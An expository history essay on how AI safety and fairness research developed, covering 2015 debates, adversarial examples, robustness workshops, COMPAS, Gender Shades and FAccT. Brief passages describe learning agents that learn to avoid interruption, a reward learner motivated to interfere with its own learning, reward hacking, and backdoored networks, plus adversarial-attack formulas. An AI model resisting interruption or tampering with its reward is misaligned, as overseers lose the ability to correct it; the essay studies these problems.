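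Three writers reported Ng's best-known remark differently. Conn wrote that Ng compared concern about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to the star system Alpha Centauri. Krakovna wrote that Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation there, an escalation of Ng's earlier line about overpopulation on Mars. The attendee recorded two separate remarks, that working on AGI today was like working on colonising Alpha Centauri and that forming a committee about evil robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. So Ng may have used Alpha Centauri to make fun of people trying to build AGI, rather than people afraid of it. All three writers agree that Ng did not object to other people working on the subject, but Conn and Krakovna took the subject to be safety research, while the attendee took it to be AGI itself.

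According to Krakovna, Ng argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan, the moderator, replied that anyone so uncertain cannot rule out AGI in 20 years either. This seems right, and it shifts the question from when AGI will arrive to how much to prepare for the possibility. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He disagreed with the frequent implication in the press that the danger was imminent, but he wanted researchers to work on the technical, legal and social problems before they urgently needed the answers.

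According to Conn, the panellists all agreed that AI would improve step by step and not in a single "event". The attendee noted the same point and a small objection from someone who thought people might later see computers' ability to read open-ended text as the turning point. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, that prediction looks more accurate than the panel's.

In the evening Bostrom and Percy Liang of Stanford spoke, and a last panel discussed research priorities. Legg named keeping a system's goals stable, making it interruptible, containing it, and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems. The speakers also argued about interpretability, how well people can understand a model's workings. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that researchers could get it in other ways without making systems less effective. Liang said the field owed the rest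 of the world an explanation of what its systems were doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition of the term before anyone drew conclusions.

A month later, LeCun and colleagues at New York University held a conference on the future of AI. Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, quoted Selman as saying that a good number of AI researchers could imagine systems covering perhaps 90% of human intelligence within a few decades, while Dietterich emphasised the obstacles. Shanahan described two common mistakes: thinking that human-level AI is a couple of years away, and thinking that it is too distant to need much thought. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, called for best practices to minimise risks but, unlike Legg's list, his call did not include specific problems for a doctoral student to work on.

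### From debate to calls for papers

Legg's request for interruptible systems led to a paper within months. If people keep interrupting a learning machine, it receives less reward and may learn to avoid being interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford showed that some common learning methods already disregard the effect of interruptions, and that others can do so after a small change.

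Liang's subject led to a series of workshops. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), starts from the classic assumption of learning theory that a system will face the same distribution of cases in use as in training. Researchers had relaxed this assumption to allow for small differences. In June 2016, Liang, Steinhardt, Dietterich and Weller organised a workshop at ICML on handling larger ones, together with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. It took place in the same week that Amodei and colleagues published their list of five problems.

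In the call for papers for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", Steinhardt (2016) asked how a system could cope with inputs unlike any it had seen, adapt to large changes, and let people judge whether it still worked. The examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. The call did not mention extinction or superintelligence, but the organisers wanted systems that were "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the open letter of January 2015.

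The workshop met again at NIPS that December, with money from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Steinhardt added two themes to the second call: awareness, a system's ability to notice its own limits, and value learning, in which a machine works out what people want. Value learning is close to Russell's remedy. The organisers' abstract in NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* keeps awareness but leaves out value learning. They accepted papers on value learning, so the omission may only have been a matter of presentation.

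That meeting had 29 papers, according to CSER, which sponsored such workshops to "embed safety in the wider field" and give people a place to publish. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, identified three of the papers as relevant to long-term safety. In one, Armstrong and Jan Leike studied a machine that learns what its reward is while trying to maximize it, which gives it an incentive to interfere with the learning process. Another examined the drawbacks of making robots comply too readily when people try to switch them off. In the third, Zachary Lipton and colleagues studied a learner that becomes so good at avoiding disasters that it stops seeing examples of them, forgets what they are like and then causes one. To prevent this, they added an "intrinsic fear", a second model that estimates how close the current situation is to a catastrophe.

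A researcher with no interest in superintelligence could have written the paper on forgetting. Defining the subject as reliability had the advantage that people with very different fears could review one another's work. It also means that readers can infer little from the 29 papers about how many participants expected a catastrophe.

### How robustness got a score

Robustness researchers already had a test that anyone could run. Since at least 2004, data-mining researchers had studied opponents who try to fool a classifier. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues presented a paper at KDD about spammers who reword messages to get past a filter. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network label a school bus as an ostrich. The same altered picture often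 fooled other networks too. An input deliberately changed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example.

Szegedy's team needed a slow search to find each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient method, which needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The original picture is x, a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change to every pixel. In the resulting picture, x′, every pixel value has shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

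Tiny changes to an image's pixels can change a classifier's label because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of about 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 per pixel is invisible. But if every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by 0.007 × 0.001 × 150,000, or about 1.05, which may be enough to change the label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.003. Goodfellow and colleagues made changes of this size to a picture that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

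They also trained a network on such pictures. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, this cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT turned this into a general training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker chooses a change δ from the set S of permitted changes (usually all those that change no pixel's value by more than ε) to make the loss L as large as possible. In the outer part, the designer chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average, where E is the average over pictures x and labels y drawn from the data. Ordinary training is the special case in which no change is permitted.

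Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Madry's team approximated it with many small gradient steps, and pulled the picture back into S whenever it strayed outside. Their results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, show why one step was not enough. The figures are the share of photographs that each network labelled correctly:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
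|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On many-step examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained on one-step adversarial examples looked almost perfect until someone tried a better attack, and other defences kept failing in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to use, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. An ordinary test set stays fixed, but attackers can always devise new attacks, so a robustness score is only as good as the attacks used to measure it.

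One response was to prove a limit on the error an attack could cause. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a digit classifier and produced a proof that no attack could raise its error rate above 35%, provided that no pixel changed by more than 0.1. Russell and colleagues had asked for this kind of theorem in 2015 and had described its weakness, which is that the guarantee doesn't apply if an attacker breaks the condition.

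### Whether the test matched real attacks

Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers would almost never limit themselves to changes too small for people to notice. They looked for situations that require such small changes and could not find a convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A person uploading a pirated film can crop it or add a border, as long as it is still worth watching. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. An applicant who wants to fool a bank's loan program would lie about whatever the bank cannot check rather than change every answer by a fraction of a percent.

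Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack that takes no skill, in which the attacker waits for an input that the system gets wrong by itself. In Madry's results, training on many-step examples raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%, so an attacker who could only choose among ordinary pictures would have found the "robust" network easier to fool. Gilmer's group supported continuing the research but wanted papers about security to specify a realistic attacker and papers with other motives to state them. The criticism came from inside the field, since Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient method, co-wrote the paper.

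Goodfellow and Madry then joined Nicholas Carlini and others in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The paper gives three reasons for the research, only one of which is defence against attackers. The others are to find out how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since people are not fooled by changes they cannot see. There is also a logical reason to test small changes. A realistic attacker, who may do anything, may also make a tiny change, so a system that fails against tiny changes will fail against that attacker too. But resisting tiny changes doesn't show that a system will resist a realistic attacker, which was the point of the original objection.

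In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in Madry's group added faint patterns to photographs until a network mistook, for example, dogs for cats, and then labelled those photographs "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures recognised unaltered cats far more often than it would have by chance. The patterns must therefore carry real information about cats that people don't use. On this view, adversarial examples are worth studying even if no attacker ever uses one, because they show that a network can score well for reasons its designers would not recognise.

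Other researchers tested systems on ordinary image damage instead of deliberate attacks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. A self-driving car is much more likely to meet fog than a mathematically optimized attack. The benchmark also let researchers compare their systems by a single number again.

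### Safety workshops from 2019 to 2022

In January 2019 Goodfellow gave a talk called "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety" at SafeAI, a new workshop at the AAAI conference in Honolulu. The workshop's organisers came from universities, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a French state research institute and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Their call for papers listed 18 topics, including the safety of AGI. Some, such as certifying a system and monitoring it while it runs, came from aircraft and car engineering. Others, including side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight, matched problems that Amodei and colleagues had described.

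The programme of the 2019 SafeAI workshop at AAAI was mostly about existing technology. dblp's index of the proceedings, *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019), lists five sessions, on safe planning, AGI and new paradigms, automated driving, safety requirements, and adversarial machine learning. The AGI session had only two papers, though the proceedings open with an invited talk on why an AGI should not have a utility function. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), there were 22 papers in total, and an IBM team won the best paper prize for work on detecting backdoors. When a network has a backdoor, doctored pictures that receive the attacker's chosen label produce different internal activity from unaltered pictures with the same label. The IBM team sorted the internal activity for each label into two groups and checked whether one of them came from doctored pictures.

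A sister workshop, AISafety, began that August at IJCAI in Macao and gave more space to the problem of badly chosen goals. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists a paper by Krakovna, Legg and two DeepMind colleagues on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase. Their method penalises a robot for each situation that its action puts out of reach, compared with doing nothing at that moment. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because it can't be undone, whereas moving a chair brings almost none. Another session combined value alignment with ethics and bias, and included a paper on finding bias in datasets. Fairness researchers had their own conference by then, and bias was a small part of the AISafety programme.

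Three years later, the organisers of SafeAI sent out the same 18 topics, word for word. AISafety's organisers changed their list only slightly, although they now wrote that researchers "must also consider" the connection between present systems and AGI. Language models appear on neither list, despite their prominence in the 2021 agenda. The lists suggest that the organisers still thought of AI mainly as something that drives a car or runs a factory, though a call for papers is a poor guide to what people submit. AISafety's organisers also welcomed papers that IJCAI had rejected, which made the workshop a useful outlet but not one that would do much for a young researcher's reputation.

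The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 addressed existential risk much more directly. It took place on 9 December, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, but the organisers had announced the workshop months earlier. It used the four headings of the 2021 agenda. To the organisers' knowledge, it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers, which could cover topics such as robustness without mentioning existential risk. They offered another $50,000 to researchers who explained well how their work bore on existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments about it. The second prize suggests that the organisers did not expect many people to write about existential risk without a financial incentive.

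## How fairness grew from data-mining papers into a conference

By the time the ML Safety workshop offered its prizes in 2022, fairness researchers had been running their own conference for more than four years. Some of their earliest work came from data mining, which had already been the subject of a public dispute about the harm it could do through surveillance.

### The dispute over Total Information Awareness

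In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching a vast collection of personal records. Senator Russ Feingold introduced a Data-Mining Moratorium Act in January 2003. In his speech in the Congressional Record (2003), he called on the government to suspend the project until Congress knew whether the benefits were worth the loss of privacy.

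The ACM's US policy committee published its own objections in Communications of the ACM that March. The committee doubted that anyone could keep such a database secure, and expected some officials to misuse it. It also warned that because the project would search the whole population, even a tiny rate of false positives would label many law-abiding Americans as possible terrorists. One mistake per thousand people would mean about 290,000 mistakes in a country of 290 million.

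Many data miners seem to have worried more about their field's reputation. In 2003, the data miners' newsletter KDnuggets ran a poll, *Is Data Mining a Threat to Civil Liberties*, on whether people saw data mining as a threat because of the project. Of 124 voters, 38% said many people did, 36% said only a few privacy advocates did, and 10% said no. The question was about other people's opinions, so the votes don't show whether the voters themselves saw a threat. One commenter argued that the project was not really data mining, because there were too few known terrorists for a program to learn from. Another, who signed as Tom Dietterich, wrote that calling data mining "just a technology" did nothing to prevent its abuse.

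That July the newsletter's editor, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), announced an open letter titled *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties* from the executive committee of the ACM group that runs KDD. The committee was responding to bad press. The Senate soon voted to cut off the project's funding, but data miners in another KDnuggets (2003) poll opposed a total cut. Data mining remained associated with spying, at least in the United States. When KDnuggets asked in 2007 whether the term "data mining" was becoming tainted, 41% of 195 voters thought it was still fine to use, while 45% preferred "knowledge discovery" or "predictive analytics".

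Other data miners treated privacy as a technical problem. Sarawagi (2003) announced a special privacy and security issue of the ACM group's newsletter. It included articles on cryptographic methods for mining private data and on the "inference problem", in which someone works out a secret from facts that look harmless. A few years later, researchers in Pisa applied similar reasoning to discrimination.

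### Finding discrimination in a database

At KDD, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* that a bank cannot make its decisions fair just by deleting sensitive details such as race from its records. Their longer account, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), notes that people usually saw data mining as a threat to fair treatment. A program that learns from prejudiced decisions may well repeat them, but the same methods can search old decisions for prejudice, whether a person or a program made them.

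They wrote the patterns in a database as rules. In the rule *A*, *B* → *C*, *A* is membership of a group that the law protects, *B* is any other set of facts about the applicant, and *C* is the decision. The rule's confidence is the share of people matching *A* and *B* who received decision *C*. To measure the effect of *A*, they divided this by the confidence of the same rule without *A*:

extended lift = conf(*A*, *B* → *C*) / conf(*B* → *C*)

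In their example, a bank gives a bad credit rating to 25% of all applicants from New York City and 75% of black applicants there, so the extended lift is 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, α, and the method classifies any rule that reaches it as discriminatory. The threshold represents the line between lawful and unlawful treatment, and the mathematics does not determine where it falls.

The method can also detect discrimination when the bank has not recorded race. Suppose 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood get a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of the people there are black. Of every 100 applicants, 80 are then black and only 5 have a good rating. Even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 94%, have a bad rating, which is more than 3.7 times the city's average. This is redlining, in which a lender refuses a whole neighbourhood and so refuses an ethnic group.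 Ruggieri and colleagues compare their reasoning to identifying people in an anonymous database by combining the data with outside knowledge.

A small relative difference in approval rates can hide a large one in refusal rates. In a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, 96.3% of one group of people who wanted to buy a used car had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women in that group who were not single, a ratio of 0.88. The shares with a bad rating were 3.7% and 15.4%, a ratio of more than 4. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test that uses the larger of the two ratios.

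That example also shows a weakness, because the group included only 13 such women, two of whom had bad ratings. When the program accepted rules that applied to as few as three customers, it produced 20 million rules about protected groups. Some of these would have a high extended lift by chance, so an auditor would have to treat a high value as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

The work was intended for auditors, regulators and consumer councils, and it soon attracted lawyers. In *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (2011), Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues proposed a joint research programme with legal scholars from Leiden, Bologna and Tilburg, among other places. A few weeks later, the newsletter that published it carried *Data mining reputation* (2011), an interview with Solon Barocas, a doctoral student at New York University. Barocas said that to most consumers data mining meant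 "scavenging through the data" for people's secrets. Three years later he helped start the workshop that became the field's main conference.

### The workshop and its hosts

Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML, at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In their call, they cited a 2014 White House report's warning that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and its request for more technical expertise to prevent this. Their questions for the field included "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" and how to remove bias while keeping a classifier accurate. They presented fairness both as a constraint on machine learning and as a source of new problems for it to solve, which gave researchers a professional reason to take part.

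Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance and advertising, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with fake Google users who differed only in their stated gender. Those listed as men saw far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000, though it was unclear whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Sorelle Friedler presented a method, developed with two colleagues, that ranked people within their own group and used only that rank. O'Neil pointed out that this was essentially affirmative action, which she supported. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed cryptographic records that would prove an organisation had applied the same program to everyone, though the program itself could still be unfair.

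O'Neil wrote that when she decided to study these questions in 2011, nobody else was paying attention to them, as far as she knew. The Pisa group had published at KDD in 2008. Two communities could evidently work on the same problem without noticing each other, but they grew closer over the following years. Friedler and her colleagues published their method at KDD in 2015, and KDD hosted the workshop in Halifax, Canada, in 2017.

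The second FAT/ML workshop was held in July 2015 in Lille, where ICML was meeting, and the third in November 2016 in New York, according to MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, a list of publications from a Max Planck institute. The fifth was in Stockholm in July 2018. The list also shows that the institute's researchers presented work on fair classifiers in Lille and published it in 2017 at AISTATS, an established conference on AI and statistics.

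### COMPAS and the arithmetic of errors

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica gave these researchers a problem they could state in a few lines of algebra. It had obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and compared them with whether those people reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The program's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race.

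Both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate, *p*) | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk (false positive rate, FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk (false negative rate, FNR) | 28% | 48% |
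| Share of the high-risk group who reoffended (positive predictive value, PPV) | about 62% | about 59% |

ProPublica objected to the gaps in the second and third rows, while the program's defenders emphasised the near equality in the fourth. Chouldechova showed that an identity connects all four:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend, and the program labels 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 are 70% of everyone it labels high-risk, so it gives that label to 500 people in total. The other 150 are false positives, who make up 30% of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

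In the group with a base rate of 0.3, 300 people reoffend, and the program labels 210 of them high-risk. Those 210 are 70% of the 300 people it labels high-risk. The other 90 are false positives, about 13% of the 700 people who do not reoffend. Two of the three measures are the same for both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in the first group.

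The designer could equalise the false positive rates instead. If the program labelled 30% of non-reoffenders high-risk in the lower-rate group too, it would produce 210 false positives and 210 true positives there. A high-risk label would then mean a 50% chance of reoffending in that group and a 70% chance in the other, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the group.

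### What the proofs leave open

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They considered three conditions. Calibration requires that, in each group, about 60% of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The two balance conditions require that both groups have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who do not.

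The conflict follows from averages. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, *p*. If reoffenders score *y* on average and everyone else scores *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation holds for both only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that the program predicts perfectly. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately met only when one of those two cases is approximately true.

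Their theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges, so replacing the computer with people would not remove the conflict. But it does not establish which condition matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending one. It also does not show that COMPAS was fair, or that its error rates had to differ by as much as they did.

Chouldechova argued that how much the errors matter depends on how a court uses the score. If defendants labelled high-risk go to jail for a year and the rest go free, the false positive rates above imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 5.4 months in jail, compared with 2.8 months for white ones. If the label instead leads to extra help, as it is meant to with some tools, the same error may benefit the person mislabelled. Error rates that are equal overall can also differ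 within smaller groups. Among people charged only with misdemeanours, the racial gap persisted even for those with few previous offences.

The proofs also take the base rates as given. COMPAS researchers usually measured reoffending by new arrests, which do not always match crimes committed. If the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from unequal treatment. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, made this point at a NIPS symposium on machine learning and the law in 2016, according to an attendee's notes (gcr, 2017, *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes*). Roth added that a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it may never discover that it was wrong to refuse a group.

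*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data also contained a processing error, which had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the base rates and predictive values in the table above are probably too high.

By then researchers had adopted the dataset as a benchmark. They could test a new method on it without studying a court firsthand, and they could choose among several competing definitions of fairness, each with its own score.

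### A conference of its own

The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. It was originally called FAT\* for short. The asterisk stood for the workshops it brought together, on subjects such as machine learning, recommender systems and language processing. In a press release, the organizers said they expected over 450 people and announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, chosen by a committee of 46. Admission cost $40, and the organizers had to open a waiting list.

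Having its own conference changed who could judge fairness research. A paper on discrimination law no longer had to impress reviewers mainly interested in accuracy, and *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* notes that many of the committee chairs were law professors. The two best-paper prizes went to different kinds of work, a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair and a case study of a program that helps staff screen calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

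The conference's sponsors included the MacArthur Foundation, as well as Google and Facebook, whose products the researchers studied. Some members of the community later objected to the conference's ties to industry.

The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. It has kept growing since ChatGPT's release. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) reports 725 full papers submitted in 2024 and 812 in 2025. Its *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports 985, of which the organisers accepted 325. Young researchers who wanted a career in fairness now had a selective venue, which few of the safety workshops could offer.

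### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, is probably the best-known paper in the proceedings of the first *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (PMLR, 2018). They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face by skin type and gender, then compared the programs' error rates.

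Overall, the programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time, which concealed very large differences between groups. In a follow-up paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the same companies again in August 2018:

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
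| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. This suggests that public criticism had pushed the named companies to improve, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, it is hard to say how much those companies would have improved anyway.

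In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police forces until there was a national law. The audits had given campaigners precise numbers to cite, but they can't have been the only cause, because the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender.

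*Gender Shades* measured error rates on a dataset, as machine learning papers ordinarily do, and the companies could reduce those errors without changing the product's purpose. Withdrawing the product from the police was a different kind of remedy, because a program that recognises everyone equally well may still be harmful if the police use it to follow protesters. Error rates on a set of photographs don't measure that harm.

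### The criticism of formal fairness

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi made a general version of this objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which they presented at the 2019 conference. Computer scientists like to define a component by its inputs and outputs so that they can ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argued that this habit leads fairness researchers into five traps:

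- they model the program but leave out the people who act on its output, such as a judge who follows a risk score for some defendants and overrules it for others
- they move a tool to a new setting where its assumptions no longer apply
- they treat fairness as a formula, although in law it also depends on procedure and on people's ability to contest a decision
- they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it
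- they assume that the best solution involves technology at all

Some of the criticism from Selbst and colleagues came from people who had worked on the mathematics themselves. Two of the co-authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had developed the ranking method that Friedler presented in 2014. Not everyone who did the mathematics had fallen into these traps, either. Chouldechova had written in 2016 that fairness was "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But she also warned against giving up on data-driven tools because of bad headlines, since research had generally found them more accurate than professional judgement, and human decision-makers may be biased too.

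*Roles for Computing in Social Change*, by Rediet Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and three others, gave a fuller reply at the 2020 conference. They accepted that technical work cannot solve social problems by itself, but argued that it can help people who are trying to change things. It can measure a problem, force institutions to state their exact aims, show that a technical promise cannot be kept, and draw fresh attention to an old injustice.

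The COMPAS dispute supports this reply. Without the identity, a company could have promised courts a score with equal predictive values and equal error rates, and few judges would have known that this was impossible. The reply is weaker against the last trap, because no one can settle by algebra whether a court should use risk scores at all. In practice the two sides disagreed more about how much attention the field should give formal work than about whether that work was useful.

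The conference brought in a wider range of approaches. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's report, describes new tracks for law and for social science and the humanities, as well as sessions devoted to criticism of the field itself.

The earlier emphasis was still visible in the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 that *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined. Fairness was a topic of 69%, compared with 26% each for transparency and accountability. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between groups, and few were about fair procedures. Work on accountability concentrated on technical audits and industry standards, with little on regulation. Seventeen per cent of all the papers dealt with "long-term impact", mostly meaning trust and disinformation.

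Only 23 of the 224 papers used original real-world data. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, about 17% used COMPAS and 11% used the German credit records on which the Pisa group had tested its rules. These benchmarks had made it easy to join the field, but they also let researchers study fairness without working with courts or banks.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written for, reviewed for or organised the conference. Only 60 of 918 replied, so the answers may not be typical. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how the mix of disciplines affected peer review. Some wanted separate reviewers for each discipline, and one complained that people thought they could contribute to another field after reading a handful of its papers.

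## What researchers said in public interviews

Conference papers show which dangers researchers studied. In interviews and essays, researchers also discussed dangers they had never studied, usually because a journalist or editor had asked. From late 2014, journalists and editors often asked about superintelligent machines, because Musk and Hawking had put them in the news, and they tended to ask famous researchers.

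### Kruel's emailed questions

Before the publicity about AI risk, Alexander Kruel began emailing questions to researchers. He published their replies on LessWrong, a community blog, between 2011 and 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). The 36 people listed in *Interview series on risks from AI* include Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber and a few outsiders, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel told them he was not a journalist and wanted to gauge "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI".

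The interviewer asked researchers by what year they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe was to cause human extinction within a century. None of the questions was about lost jobs or unfair decisions.

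Ten people whose answers Kruel published together disagreed widely. Richard Loosemore gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, while Kevin Korb gave it the same chance by 2200. Peter Gacs put the chance of human extinction from AI near 1%, and Monica Anderson put it at 0.00% because she thought people could always unplug a fallible machine. Donald Loveland said 95%, but he was answering an earlier version of the question with no time limit, and he expected artificial minds to replace humans through a kind of evolution. After Korb complained that everyone goes extinct eventually, Kruel limited the question to the next century.

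The answers can't be averaged, and the people who gave them were not a representative sample of the field. Kruel said he had no well-defined method for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to people with many citations, people listed on Wikipedia, people he found through keyword searches, and anyone his readers suggested. Researchers who thought the questions were silly could ignore his email.

Laurent Orseau doubted that anyone could build a provably friendly AI but called the problem "quite important". A few years later he co-wrote the paper on safely interruptible agents. Loveland, asked how aware people were of AI's risks, brought up jobs without prompting. He thought most about "the economic repercussions of advancing AI" and expected each recession to leave more people permanently out of work.

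### Thirty-three researchers name a risk

Daniel Faggella's company TechEmergence, now called Emerj, asked researchers a more open question about what they considered the most pressing or likely risk from AI in the next 20 years and in the next 100. All but one of the researchers had a doctorate. Emerj's *Risks of AI* sorts the 33 answers about the next 20 years into categories. Automation and the economy came first with 36%, general mismanagement had 15% and autonomous weapons had 12%. Another 18% of respondents saw or named no real risk.

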